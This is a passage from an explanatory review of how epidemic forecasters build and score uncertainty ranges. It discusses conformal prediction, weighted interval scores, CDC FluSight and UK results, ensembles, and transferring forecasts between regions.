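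A network can also output the parameters of a distribution, which needs fewer extreme examples because the assumed shape determines the tails. *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts* (2026) trains a network to output the mean of a negative binomial. Its simulations used weekly counts for 47 sites placed like Japan's prefectures. The network's weighted interval score was 2.8% worse than a standard negative binomial regression's when the regression could represent the true process exactly, and 3.4% better when the process had thresholds and saturation. Both scored more than 20% better than a forecast that repeated recent values. So the network gained little over a regression with the same noise distribution, even with 47 sites to learn from.

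Both approaches give the range of outcomes that are likely under the trained network, but they leave out uncertainty about the network itself. To include it, developers can train several copies from different random starting weights and pool their forecasts. But the copies learn from the same counts, so they share any mistakes those counts cause. If testing expanded throughout the example region's training data, every copy would learn the faster rise in reported cases as normal, and their agreement would be little evidence that the forecast was right.

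*The influence of ensemble size and composition* (Funk, 2026) examined forecasts that teams submitted to a European COVID-19 project. Adding more models made the combined forecast better and more stable, while picking only the better models brought no particular advantage. The paper found no clear effect of model diversity, though combining different kinds of models would be expected to help more. A single health agency will rarely have that many independent models to combine.

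A Bayesian neural network replaces some or all of its weights with probability distributions. The forecaster runs the network many times with different sampled weights and reports the spread of the results. *Forecasting infectious disease prevalence with associated uncertainty using neural networks* (2024) used Bayesian layers to forecast US flu from past rates and web searches. Over four seasons, its best network had a 10.3% lower average error than the previous best method and scored 17.1% higher on a measure of probabilistic forecasts. Network weights have no epidemiological meaning, so forecasters can't check the priors on them against clinical studies, as they can a prior for γ.

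Neural processes compare current data with past data instead of placing priors on weights. EpiFNP, a flu forecasting model from 2021, measured how closely the current season's curve resembled stretches of earlier seasons and based its forecast distribution on the closest ones. The range could widen when little in the past resembled the current season. This is a sensible way to express uncertainty, but such a model has almost nothing to compare if a region has only one recorded season.

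Ranges for small places are often too narrow. *Evaluating the contribution of weather variables to machine learning forecasts* used XGBoost to forecast cases of visceral leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease spread by sandflies, in Brazilian municipalities. The 95% ranges contained only 50.0% to 88.1% of outcomes, depending on the municipality, with a median of 80.1%.

### A second model that predicts the first one's error

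Forecasters who already have a compartmental model can keep it and train a second model to predict its error. *ML-CI*, an early example from 2021, fitted compartmental models that accounted for government restrictions, then trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the forecast error at each horizon. The training examples were synthetic, so the researchers could generate as many as they wanted. On real COVID-19 forecasts for 27 countries, the actual outcomes were more probable under the forest's ranges than under the baseline ranges. The approach assumes that the compartmental model fails on real data in the same ways as on synthetic data.

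Hao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A semi-mechanistic modeling strategy for infectious diseases forecasting*, built the range from a model's actual errors instead. They fitted an SEIR model with an added compartment for deaths to 49 COVID-19 outbreaks in the continental United States and subtracted its predictions from the observed daily cases. They then trained an LSTM network with the quantile loss to predict the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of this difference from weather, travel and the previous 12 days of cases and errors. Adding the predicted median to the SEIR model's forecast gives a corrected forecast, and adding the other two percentiles gives a 90% range.

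The correction cut the error of the compartmental forecasts by more than half. This is little evidence about the range, because Hao and colleagues used root mean squared error and a percentage error, which score only single-value forecasts. They had also smoothed the counts with a seven-day average, which removes much of the daily scatter. If the noise were independent from day to day, averaging would divide its standard deviation by about 2.6, so a range that fits the smoothed counts would be far too narrow for the raw ones.

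Each run trained on 39 outbreaks and tested on the other 10. A single region doesn't provide that many examples. A forecaster with data from only one region also needs to train the second model on errors from forecasts made before the outcomes were known, because the gap between a curve and the counts it was fitted to is usually smaller than the error of a real forecast.

### Conformal prediction

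Conformal prediction measures past errors and uses their ranking to set the width of the next range. It works with any model, including one whose workings nobody understands. In its simplest form, a forecaster:

1. fits the model to part of the data;
2. uses it to forecast n outcomes that it has not seen, called the calibration set;
3. sorts the sizes of the n errors from smallest to largest;
4. takes the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the share of misses allowed;
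5. puts that distance on either side of the next forecast.

Suppose the past errors and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. The next error is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The chance that it is no larger than the error in position m is at least m/(n + 1), and step 4 picks m so that this is at least 1 − α. The proof doesn't depend on how accurate the model is, so the guarantee holds even for a bad model, though its range will be wide.

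When n errors are ranked from smallest to largest, a 95% range uses the error at position 0.95(n + 1), rounded up. With 19 errors the position is 19, so the range uses the largest error. With 18 errors it is 18.05, which rounds up to 19, and because there is no 19th error, only an infinitely wide range keeps the guarantee. A 90% range needs at least 9 errors and a 99% range needs at least 99. A forecaster who wants separate 2.5% limits above and below needs at least 39, because each side has its own ranking.

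Suppose the worked region has 19 past two-week forecasts, and each error is the absolute difference between the logarithms of the forecast and the outcome. If the largest error is 0.52, the 95% range runs from the new forecast of 811 divided by e^0.52 to 811 multiplied by e^0.52, or about 480 to 1,360. If the largest error were 0.80, the range would be 364 to 1,805. A single poor forecast can therefore determine the width of the range.

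Even with exchangeable errors, the 95% coverage is an average over the calibration sets a forecaster might have had. With 19 errors, one calibration set in ten gives a range whose true coverage is below 89%. With 199 errors, that threshold rises to about 93%.

Conformal prediction can also correct a range built by propagation. The forecaster divides each past error by the standard deviation that the model gave for that forecast, then ranks the ratios. If the 19th ratio is 2.6, the worked region's range becomes 811 divided and multiplied by e^(2.6 × 0.222), or about 455 to 1,445. Propagation determines which forecasts get wider ranges, and the past errors correct the overall scale. This seems the best use of both methods for a region with little history, since the 19 errors are used to estimate only one number.

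### Autocorrelated weeks and a single season

Epidemic forecast errors are not exchangeable. A model that underestimates growth this week will probably do so again next week, and two-week forecasts issued a week apart overlap. If neighbouring weekly errors have a correlation of 0.6, then 19 of them are equivalent to about five independent ones, by a standard approximation for averages. Collecting 19 errors from non-overlapping two-week forecasts would take 38 weeks, which is longer than most flu seasons.

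Correlation also makes misses cluster in consecutive weeks. A range might contain 95 of 100 weekly outcomes and still miss five of the ten weeks in which cases were rising fastest. It would have the stated 95% coverage overall but only 50% in those ten weeks, when a health agency most needs a reliable range.

Having data from only one season is a worse problem, because a season contains one rise, one peak and one decline. Suppose the worked region's 19 errors come from a quiet period in which forecasts were never wrong by more than 0.15 on the log scale. The range for day 14 would be about 700 to 940, and a 10% fall in β would put the outcome outside it. Nineteen more quiet weeks would not help, because the forecaster needs errors from periods of rapid change, and there are few of those in a region that has had only one wave.

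### Ranges that adapt

Adaptive conformal methods widen the range after a miss and narrow it after a success. Li and Rodríguez (2025), in *Neural Conformal Control for Time Series Forecasting*, give the standard rule. The forecaster uses a working miss rate α_t in place of the target α and updates it after each outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \eta\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. With a target of 0.05 and a step size of 0.02, a miss lowers the working rate from 0.050 to 0.031, and a success raises it to 0.051. Over a long run, the share of misses approaches 5% even if the data are not exchangeable. Li and Rodríguez note that no method can guarantee the same for each individual week of a time series unless its ranges are infinitely wide.

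The rule needs more data than a single region usually has. At a working rate of 0.031, a finite range needs at least 32 past errors. After two misses in a row, the rate is 0.012 and a finite range needs at least 83 errors. After three, the rate is negative and the range is infinite however many errors there are. The rule also reacts late, because the outcome of a two-week forecast arrives two weeks after the forecast, or later if reports are slow. Several more forecasts may go out before the first miss has any effect.

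The rule also adjusts each percentage separately, so a 90% range can be wider than the 95% range. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention rejects forecasts with such crossings. In Li and Rodríguez's tests, the ranges from some adaptive methods were in the right order in as few as 0% of cases. Their method trains a neural network to predict the size of the next error from past errors and other data such as travel, with a penalty for crossed ranges. A final correction based on recent misses keeps the long-run guarantee. The method had better coverage and accuracy across datasets on epidemics, electricity demand and weather, but it still guarantees only average coverage over time.

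### Conformal ranges for Rt and for model parameters

The reproduction number, Rt, is never observed, so an estimate's past errors can't be measured directly and ranked. *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* measures them against a surrogate for the true value. The latest days contain little information about Rt, so the method smooths them heavily towards a flat line. The usual interval formula counts only random variation and ignores the bias from this smoothing, so its intervals are often too narrow for those days. The conformal version sets the width from the past errors against the surrogate instead.

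For US flu in 2023/24, the 95% conformal bands built from each week's data contained the curve estimated at the end of the season 96% of the time. The bands from EpiNow2, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for flu, contained EpiNow2's own end-of-season curve 76% of the time. Because each method was compared with its own later estimate, these figures measure how stable the estimates were, not how close they came to the true Rt. Simulated flu seasons, where the true Rt is known, also favored the conformal bands, with a gap between stated and actual coverage that was nearly 50% smaller. The researchers acknowledge that time series break the exchangeability assumption and that the bands have no guaranteed coverage.

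*Conformalized Physics-Informed Weak Regression for Parameter Estimation in Epidemic Models* (Engsig-Karup, 2026) takes its calibration errors from simulated epidemics instead, because a region has only one true value of γ and so can't supply a set of past errors in γ. The method simulates thousands of epidemics with known parameters, adds noise like that in the data, estimates the parameters of each epidemic and ranks the errors. A further factor widens the intervals for datasets that fit the equations badly. The complete calibration takes less than two minutes.

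In 88 tests covering eleven disease models, intervals designed to contain all of a model's parameters at once 90% of the time did so 87 to 92% of the time. The same models generated the test and calibration epidemics, so exchangeability held by design, and coverage near 90% mainly confirms that the calculation works. The benchmark data were also much better than a health agency's, because they tracked the models' compartments directly, with at most 1% noise. Engsig-Karup states that the guarantee does not cover errors that the simulations leave out. In the worked region, if expanded testing had produced part of the recent growth, cases might reach only 405 a day, half the forecast. Simulations with a constant reported fraction would not include that possibility.

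## How are forecast ranges scored, and how good are current models?

In three recent flu seasons, the combined forecast of hospital admissions from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) scored 26 to 44% better than repeating last week's figure. Its 95% ranges contained 81 to 92% of outcomes. Such ranges miss the outcome most often around the peak, when hospitals most need them.

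### The interval score

The interval score charges a forecast for the width of its range and adds a penalty if the outcome falls outside. For a range from l to u that should contain a share 1 − α of outcomes, and an outcome y, the score is

$$IS_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,[y<l] + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,[y>u]$$

Each square bracket equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. The penalty for a miss rises with the range's confidence level, with each case beyond the limit adding 4 points for a 50% range, 20 for a 90% range and 40 for a 95% range.

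The weighted interval score (WIS) combines several ranges with the median. Bracher and colleagues introduced it in 2021, according to *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior* (2025). With K ranges and a median m,

$$WIS = \frac{1}{K+\frac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,IS_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

Suppose a forecaster gives a median of 200 admissions, a 50% range of 170 to 240 and a 90% range of 120 to 330, and 350 people are admitted.

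| Part of the forecast | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 350 − 200 = 150 | 0.5 | 75 |
| 50% range | 70 + 4 × 110 = 510 | 0.25 | 127.5 |
| 90% range | 210 + 20 × 20 = 610 | 0.05 | 30.5 |

The contributions add up to 233, and dividing by 2.5 gives a WIS of 93.2. If 210 people had been admitted, the WIS would have been 13.2, mostly from the widths of the two ranges.

The WIS is twice the average quantile loss over all the percentiles in the forecast, so a network trained on the quantile loss is also trained to lower its WIS. The WIS is a proper score, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the percentiles they believe. If a forecast is a single curve with no range, every percentile equals the median and the WIS equals the absolute error. A forecast with a good range scores lower than the absolute error of its median.

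### Why forecasters need both coverage and WIS

Coverage is easy to game. A forecaster could simply widen every range. They could also get exactly 95% coverage by publishing a range from zero to the whole population for 19 weeks and a range certain to miss in the twentieth.

Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) give a less contrived example in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, which tests ways of combining flu forecasts. The 95% ranges of two of their national combinations for 2022–23 had the same coverage, 78.8%, but one combination had a WIS of 2,502 and the other 9,145. The second had a mean absolute error of 5,340, so publishing its central figures without ranges would have scored better.

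The WIS has the opposite weakness, because it gives only a small penalty to ranges that are too narrow. The table shows the expected score for a forecaster whose errors are normally distributed and who reports 23 percentiles, as US flu forecasters do.

| Width of the ranges, compared with the correct width | 50% ranges contain | 95% ranges contain | WIS, compared with the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
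| Zero (a single curve) | 0% | 0% | 59% worse |
| One quarter | 13% | 38% | 28% worse |
| Half | 26% | 67% | 11% worse |
| Correct | 50% | 95% | |
| Double | 82% | almost 100% | 18% worse |

A forecaster whose ranges are half as wide as they should be can therefore score better than a well-calibrated one whose central forecasts are slightly worse. But anyone who plans around the upper limit will see it exceeded in about one week in six, instead of one in forty.

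### Why percentage error says nothing about a range

Many machine-learning papers report only the percentage error of a single curve. Redman and Mullany (2026) point out in *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* that an error measured on the median ignores every other percentile. Suppose two forecasters both predict 811 cases for the worked region, the first with a 95% range of 633 to 989 and the second with a 95% range of 805 to 817. If 900 cases occur, both have an error of 9.9%, but from the median and 95% range alone, the first scores 36 and the second 85.

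A paper that gives only the percentage error has not tested its range, even if its charts have shaded bands around the curve.

### Relative scores and the choice of scale

A WIS of 93.2 is hard to interpret by itself, because the score depends on how many admissions there were and how hard the week was to predict. Relative WIS divides a model's score by a baseline's score on the same forecasts, so a value below 1 means the model did better than the baseline. CDC's baseline for flu uses last week's count as its median and bases its range on the size of past weekly changes. If the baseline scored 120 in the example above, the relative WIS would be 0.78.

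A comparison must score both models on the same weeks and places. Otherwise, a team can improve its average score by skipping the hard ones. CDC leaves out models whose teams submit less than 75% of the forecasts.

Scoring raw counts also lets the largest places dominate the average. If every number in the example were 100 times larger, the WIS would be 9,320 instead of 93.2, although the forecast would be no worse. Taking logarithms of the forecast and the outcome before scoring gives a WIS of about 0.34 in both cases. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* used the log scale, left out the national forecast and averaged scores with a geometric mean, which also reduces the effect of a few weeks with very poor scores.

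The choice of scale can change the ranking. CDC's combined forecast ranked second in 2023–24 on CDC's measure. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (Lemaitre and Lessler, 2026) ranked it 8th of 33 on total WIS in raw counts, although the two comparisons also included different models.

Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* that hospital managers care about absolute numbers, because beds and staff are limited, while public health officials may care more about direction. The team therefore scored England's forecasts with both the WIS per head of population and the ranked probability score, which compares the forecast probabilities of a decrease, a stable trend and an increase with what happened. A forecaster who gives these 10%, 20% and 70% scores 0.05 if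 admissions increase and 0.65 if they decrease.

### Moving the forecast date forward

A fair test gives the model only the data that existed on each past forecast date, as in live forecasting. The tester moves that date forward a week at a time and scores all the forecasts at the end. Splitting the weeks at random into training and test sets breaks this rule, because the model then learns from weeks after the ones it has to predict.

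*Season summary 2025*, a review by the Delphi forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, compares one flu model's results on the data available at the time and on revised data. The revised data improved the model's score by about 20% and also improved its coverage, mostly before and during the peak. In England the revisions were small, averaging 4% for flu and 1.3% for COVID-19. Even so, when Kennedy and colleagues rebuilt the season's forecasts with revised data and end-of-season settings, the rebuilt forecasts usually did better than the ones the agency had issued.

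A test can also use only earlier data for each forecast and still be run after the season has ended. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a Google system that searches for better forecasting programs. For each period of the 2024–25 COVID-19 season, the system chose a model using the preceding six weeks and then forecast the next period. This kept later counts out of the fitting, but the people designing the test already knew how the season had gone. Submitting live forecasts to a public forecasting project removes any doubt about whether that knowledge influenced the test.

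### The FluSight challenge

CDC has run a flu forecasting challenge, FluSight, every season since 2013–14 except 2020–21. In 2024–25, according to Redman and Mullany, teams forecast weekly hospital admissions for 53 places: the 50 states, Washington DC, Puerto Rico and the country as a whole. They gave 23 percentiles for each place at each of three horizons, so a full weekly submission had 3,657 numbers. Participation is growing. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) lists 37 forecasts from 29 groups, and its *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) lists 53 forecasts from 43 groups in early December.

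*Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) reports that only six of 23 models beat the baseline in 2021–22. In 2023–24, the baseline beat only nine of 28 models. The difference may not reflect better models, because the seasons were not equally hard and the baseline, which repeats last week's figure, does worst in a season with sharp swings.

Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten seasons of forecasts in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* and found that no type of model was consistently best. Statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine-learning ones through 2019–20, when teams forecast doctor visits for flu-like illness, but lost that advantage when the target changed to hospital admissions. CDC's combined forecast was near the top every year.

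Teams that had taken part for longer also tended to forecast better, and the link was statistically significant in four seasons. This may be because teams improve with experience, or because teams with poor results are more likely to drop out.

### Combining models

CDC builds its ensemble by taking the median of the values that the teams submitted for each place, horizon and percentile. If five models put the 95th percentile at 300, 320, 330, 350 and 5,000 admissions, the median is 330 and the mean is 1,260, so one broken model has little effect on the median.

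This ensemble is untrained, meaning that every model counts equally. Frutos and colleagues tested whether it helps to favour models that have done well lately. They gave model m the weight

$$w_m = \frac{e^{-\theta\, \text{rWIS}_m}}{\sum_j e^{-\theta\, \text{rWIS}_j}}$$

where rWIS is the model's relative WIS over the last two, four or six weeks and θ sets how strongly past scores count. At θ = 2, a model with a relative WIS of 0.7 gets 3.3 times the weight of one with 1.3. They capped each weight at 30%, and tried weighted medians and weighted means.

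| Season and places | Untrained ensemble, compared with the baseline | Its 95% ranges contained | Best trained ensemble | Its gain over the untrained one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23, national | 30% better | 80.8% | Median, 4 weeks | 3% |
| 2022–23, states and territories | 27% better | 81.2% | Median, 2 weeks | 13% |
| 2023–24, national | 26% better | 90.7% | Median, 6 weeks | 9% |
| 2023–24, states and territories | 26% better | 92.1% | Mean, 6 weeks | 6% |
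| 2024–25, national | 44% better | 91.7% | Mean, 2 weeks | 20% |
| 2024–25, states and territories | 40% better | 91.4% | Median, 2 weeks | 4% |

A trained ensemble scored best every time, but it was not always the same one, and nobody could have known in advance which to use. The six-week median beat the untrained ensemble in the first two seasons, then did 8% worse nationally in the third. Frutos and colleagues suspect that short training windows work better in seasons with rapid swings and long ones in steadier seasons. They suggest that the untrained median may remain the better choice for now. The national coverage figures are rough, because each comes from fewer than 100 overlapping forecasts of a single season.

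COVID-19 forecasting produced a similar result. Frutos and colleagues recall that trained ensembles did well for deaths, where the best models stayed the best, and less well for cases, where the models' skill varied from week to week. Flu admissions seem more like COVID-19 cases in this respect.

### InfluPaint and Google's model

Lemaitre and Lessler's InfluPaint is a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. It treats a flu season as an image, with weeks along one side, places along the other and brightness showing the number of admissions. The network learns to turn random noise into plausible seasons. To make a forecast, it fills in the missing weeks after the known ones, and repeating this 512 times gives a range.

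Each flu season gives only one training example, so Lemaitre and Lessler added 1,240 simulated seasons to their 20 real ones. A mix weighted 30% real and 70% simulated worked best. Training on real seasons alone was 9% worse, and training on simulated seasons alone was 12% worse.

The live results and the tests run afterwards on final data differ sharply.

| Season | Test | Rank | 50% ranges contained | 90% ranges contained |
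|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Live | 9th of 17 | 36% | |
| 2023–24 | Live | 24th of 27 | 28.7% | 71.7% |
| 2023–24 | Afterwards | 5th of 33 | 48% | 85% |
| 2024–25 | Live | 1st of 36 | 14.8% | 52.6% |
| 2024–25 | Afterwards | 8th of 43 | 51% | 85% |

The first rank is for absolute error and the others are for WIS in raw counts. InfluPaint doesn't correct for reporting delay, which was a problem every week in live use but not when it used final data. Its developers also improved the program between seasons, so it's impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from the data.

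Over its three live seasons, the model rose to first place while its 50% ranges, poor at the start, became far worse. By the normal-distribution table above, its ranges in 2024–25 were between a quarter and a half of the correct width. This raised its WIS by perhaps 11 to 28%, but its central forecasts were accurate enough to offset the increase.

On relative WIS, InfluPaint came only 11th that season, with 0.71. Delphi also has a different leader on average WIS, a model called PSI-PROF. Lemaitre and Lessler included any model that had submitted at least 70% of its forecasts, so the two lists may cover different weeks. Delphi found that a single model's scores usually varied by more than their average, so small gaps between the leading models mean little.

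Google had the best model for flu admissions in 2025–26, as Shamsi (2026) announced in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations*. Google had entered it live as Google_SAI-FluEns. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) covers 39 models, 12 of which beat the baseline in every jurisdiction. CDC's own ensemble was one of the 12 and ranked 7th overall, down from 2nd two years earlier.

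First place is good evidence that Google's central forecasts were accurate, since the test was live and had many entrants. It is much weaker evidence about the ranges, because InfluPaint led a ranking even though its 50% ranges contained only one outcome in seven.

### England and Germany

The UK Health Security Agency forecasts hospital admissions in England each week for the following 14 days. It combines several of its own models and publishes 50% and 90% ranges for the country, its regions and about 42 local health boards. In winter 2024–25, Kennedy and colleagues found that the 90% ranges contained close to 90% of outcomes. The 50% ranges often contained more than half, so they were somewhat too wide. The flu ranges contained a smaller share of outcomes in mid-November, when admissions rose earlier than expected.

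For flu, the ensemble's average WIS was 5.6 admissions a day per ten million people, compared with 13.4 for the individual models. For COVID-19, which barely changed that winter, the ensemble was 2% worse than the average individual model (4.69 against 4.61), although the paper's abstract describes it as 2% better. Combining models helps most when their forecasts differ, and they differ little when an epidemic is flat.

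Direction was harder to predict than the coverage figures suggest. The agency calls a change of 20% or more over two weeks an increase or a decrease, and anything smaller stable. Its most likely category was right for this share of forecasts, where guessing at random would give 33%:

| | Local health boards | Regions | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 35% | 33% | 56% |
| Flu | 51% | 59% | 63% |

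Forecasts are less useful for areas with smaller populations. FluSight shows the same pattern: in 2023–24, populous states such as Texas and California had lower (better) relative WIS than less populous jurisdictions such as Alaska.

In the same winter, a live project in Germany used eight models to forecast doctor visits and severe respiratory admissions. Schienle (2026) reports in *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* that the forecasts were well calibrated overall and that most models beat simple benchmarks. The ensemble was among the best but did not consistently beat the individual models.

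### The peak

In FluSight's 2023–24 season, coverage was lowest for 30 December 2023, when admissions peaked. Delphi found that every model's errors in 2024–25 were about twice as large near the peak as before or after it. In 2025–26, national admissions passed 40,000 a week and peaked in the week ending 27 December. Both the 50% and 95% ranges from CDC's ensemble missed the late-December rise and the mid-January fall.

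Models err in opposite directions at the peak, depending on how they are built. Redman and Mullany's model for 2024–25 learns the recent pattern of change and continues it. It did well at the start and end of the season but overshot the peak so badly that its score for the whole season was worse than the baseline's. In England, the model that most closely extended current growth did worst around the flu peak, while models with flat forecasts did well.

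Delphi's models predicted the 2024–25 downturn far too early, and so did the good models from other teams. In Germany, many models predicted that severe respiratory admissions would start falling in late January, but the decline began in mid-February.

In England, the agency pauses its forecasts over Christmas and New Year. That winter the flu peak fell during the pause, so hospitals also had to rely on old forecasts in the worst weeks. When Kennedy and colleagues later ran the models for the missing period, the results were poor.

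Even a well-run forecasting system has to publish wide ranges after a peak. On 11 February 2026, CDC's ensemble forecast between 4,100 and 24,000 national flu admissions for the week ending 28 February, which is equivalent to dividing and multiplying a central figure by 2.4. The two-week range for the region in the worked example used a factor of only 1.54, which is probably too narrow for an epidemic near its turning point.

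## Does a range built in one region hold in another?

A range built in one region holds in another only if forecast errors are about as large there, which is often not the case. When two statisticians predicted air pollution in American states that they had left out of the data, their 90% ranges contained 98% of outcomes in the third of states that were easiest to predict and 74% in the hardest third. Epidemic forecasters have rarely measured this directly, but in the best available test, on dengue, the ranges also contained too few outcomes.

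### Why past errors stop being a guide

The worked region's conformal range runs from 480 to 1,360 reported cases a day, because the largest of the region's 19 past errors was 0.52 on the log scale. Suppose a forecaster uses the same width for a neighbouring region that also reports 200 cases a day, growing at 0.10, so its forecast is also 811. The table shows what could happen there instead, calculated from the SEIR equations.

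| What happens in the neighbouring region | Reported cases a day, day 14 | Inside the borrowed range? |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions match the worked region | 811 | Yes |
| Testing doubled ρ during the two weeks of fitting data, then levelled off | about 405 | No |
| Testing doubles ρ during the forecast | about 1,620 | No |
| People cut their contacts by a fifth on the day of the forecast | about 440 | No |
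| Health workers start isolating an extra 10% of infectious people each day | about 390 | No |
| Only 95,000 people are still susceptible | about 630 | Yes |

The worked region's 19 errors came from a period when ρ was steady, so no ranking of them can account for a testing change. After such a change, new errors are not exchangeable with these 19, and the range will keep missing every week until testing settles.

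Reporting delays cause a similar problem by shifting the forecast itself. In the earlier example where reports arrived more slowly than the forecaster assumed, the forecast was about 450 instead of 811. With the borrowed width, the range around that forecast would end at about 760, below 811.

When few people are susceptible, because the region is small or most people are immune, the effect on forecast error is mild at two weeks. The error grows quickly after that because the forecast keeps rising while the region runs out of people to infect.

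Forecasts are also noisier in smaller populations. A region with a twentieth of the population might report 10 cases a day. Even if its counts have only Poisson scatter, a two-week forecast from an exponential curve fitted to 14 days of counts has an error with a standard deviation of about 0.59 on the log scale, compared with 0.13 in the worked region. A range with the borrowed width of 0.52 would contain only about 62% of outcomes.

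### How much one country's cities differ

Sun, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *A study of the attenuation stage of a global infectious disease*, fitted one SEIR-type model to COVID-19 in 136 Chinese cities after the national response of 23 January 2020. The model assumes that the transmission rate started at 1.12 in every city and was then multiplied each day by a constant factor below 1, so a smaller factor means faster control. Fuzhou had the lowest factor and Harbin the highest among the 15 cities whose estimates the paper lists.

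| | Fuzhou | Harbin | Range across 15 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported fraction | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.37 to 0.50 |
| Latent period | 2.95 days | 3.71 days | 2.95 to 3.76 days |
| Infectious period | 3.10 days | 3.58 days | 3.10 to 3.58 days |
| Daily factor on transmission | 0.676 | 0.884 | 0.676 to 0.884 |
| Time until the reproduction number falls below 1 | 2.4 days | 8.8 days | |

The last row follows from the fitted values. Fuzhou's and Harbin's disease periods differ modestly, giving two-week forecasts that differ by about 21% when β is imported at 0.45. The response to the epidemic differs far more, with the fitted transmission rate in Harbin 6.5 times Fuzhou's after a week.

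These figures probably don't measure the true variation very well. In simulations, the estimates depended on the starting ranges that Sun and colleagues gave the fitting program, which they had to narrow to get acceptable results. Giving cities the same starting ranges can make them look alike. Sun and colleagues also gave every city the same delay distribution, with a mean of about 8 days, so any real difference in delays would appear as a difference in another estimate.

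Still, the contrast is a reason to trust assumptions about control measures less than latent periods when either is taken from another region. Yang and colleagues applied Hubei's values for both elsewhere, and they also trained their network on data from another disease.

### Tests that leave whole regions out

Testing a range on randomly chosen places hides any failure in a new region, because the model was trained on similar data from nearby. A fair test is to leave out a whole region, build the model and its range from the others, and count how many of the omitted region's outcomes fall inside the range.

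Sen and Saha (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Spatially Dependent Data via Sequential Whitening*, ran this test on annual fine-particle pollution at 723 monitors in the United States, leaving out each of 49 state-level regions in turn. The 90% ranges from the three methods that used spatial information had an average coverage of 87 to 88%, slightly below the 89 to 90% they achieved on randomly chosen monitors. Coverage differed widely between states.

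Their explanation comes down to one ratio, here called v: the typical size of a region's errors divided by the size of the errors that set the range. If errors are normally distributed, a nominal 90% range has a coverage of

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.645}{v}\right) - 1$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Sen and Saha estimated the ratio from half of each region's monitors and measured coverage on the other half, in the 19 regions with at least 16 monitors.

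| Regions, grouped by estimated ratio | Average ratio v | Predicted coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 7 | 0.60 | 98.7% | 97.9% |
| Middle 6 | 0.93 | 91.5% | 90.9% |
| Highest 6 | 1.38 | 76.9% | 74.4% |

A modest number of local measurements can identify the regions where an error range built elsewhere will fail. This result won't fully apply to epidemics, because pollution readings all arrive at once, while a new region's forecast errors arrive one at a time and are correlated between neighbouring weeks.

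In *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*, Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026) tested flu forecasts on regions left out of training, but measured only the error of the central forecast. The data were the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness in ten US health regions. The table compares forecasts for later weeks in the training regions with forecasts for the left-out regions. PatchTST is a neural network that reads a series in short segments. Chronos is pretrained on time series from many fields and was used here without any training on the flu data.

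| Model | Squared error one week ahead, same regions | Squared error one week ahead, unseen regions | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 0.127 | 0.166 | 31% |
| LSTM | 0.122 | 0.197 | 61% |
| Chronos (T5-base version) | 0.151 | 0.218 | 44% |

Chronos hadn't trained on any of the regions, so its error could rise only because the second set of test data was harder. Jafari and colleagues attribute the increases in error to the difficulty of generalising to unseen regions. PatchTST's error rose by less than Chronos's, so that difficulty may not have affected it, but it probably did affect the LSTM. Averaged over horizons of one to four weeks, PatchTST's error was only 2% higher in unseen regions, while the LSTM's was 36% higher.

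Charles (2025), in *Meeting Global Health Needs via Infectious Disease Forecasting*, tested the simplest kind of transfer, using a model from one similar region unchanged in another. The pipeline forecasts six diseases that spread from animals, one month ahead, in eight countries. For each of six disease-region pairs, Charles chose a partner region in the same country with a similar number of cases over the last six months. The partner region's model had a lower error than the region's own model in three pairs, the same error in one and a higher error in two.

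Two of those pairs had no cases in the previous six months, so they were easy to forecast. The worst failure was for *Campylobacter* infections in Sweden, where Kalmar and Västmanland looked closely matched, with 122 and 124 recent cases. Using Västmanland's model in Kalmar raised the average error there from 5.0 to 17.0 cases.

Charles reports no coverage for the borrowed models. In the region where the models were fitted, coverage varied by type of model: the 95% ranges of a gradient-boosting model contained 94% of outcomes, while those of the three neural networks contained about 8%. The neural networks' ranges were already so poor that moving them to a new region could hardly make them worse.

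### Moving a dengue model to new countries

In *TREA-Net*, Shukla, Panja and colleagues (2026) tested a more careful transfer. They kept an existing forecasting model and added a correction learned in two countries with long records, Colombia (33 departments, 835 weeks) and Nicaragua (18 departments, 981 weeks). They then applied the correction to 22 Mexican and 15 Malaysian states, limiting each country to 78 or 104 weeks of data, and forecast dengue cases up to eight weeks ahead.

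The correction is a small network with three inputs: the existing model's forecast, a forecast from a locally fitted epidemic model that uses temperature and rainfall, and the gap between them. For a new country, the forecaster estimates only two numbers, a scale a and an offset b:

$$\text{corrected forecast} = \text{existing forecast} + a \times \text{learned correction} + b$$

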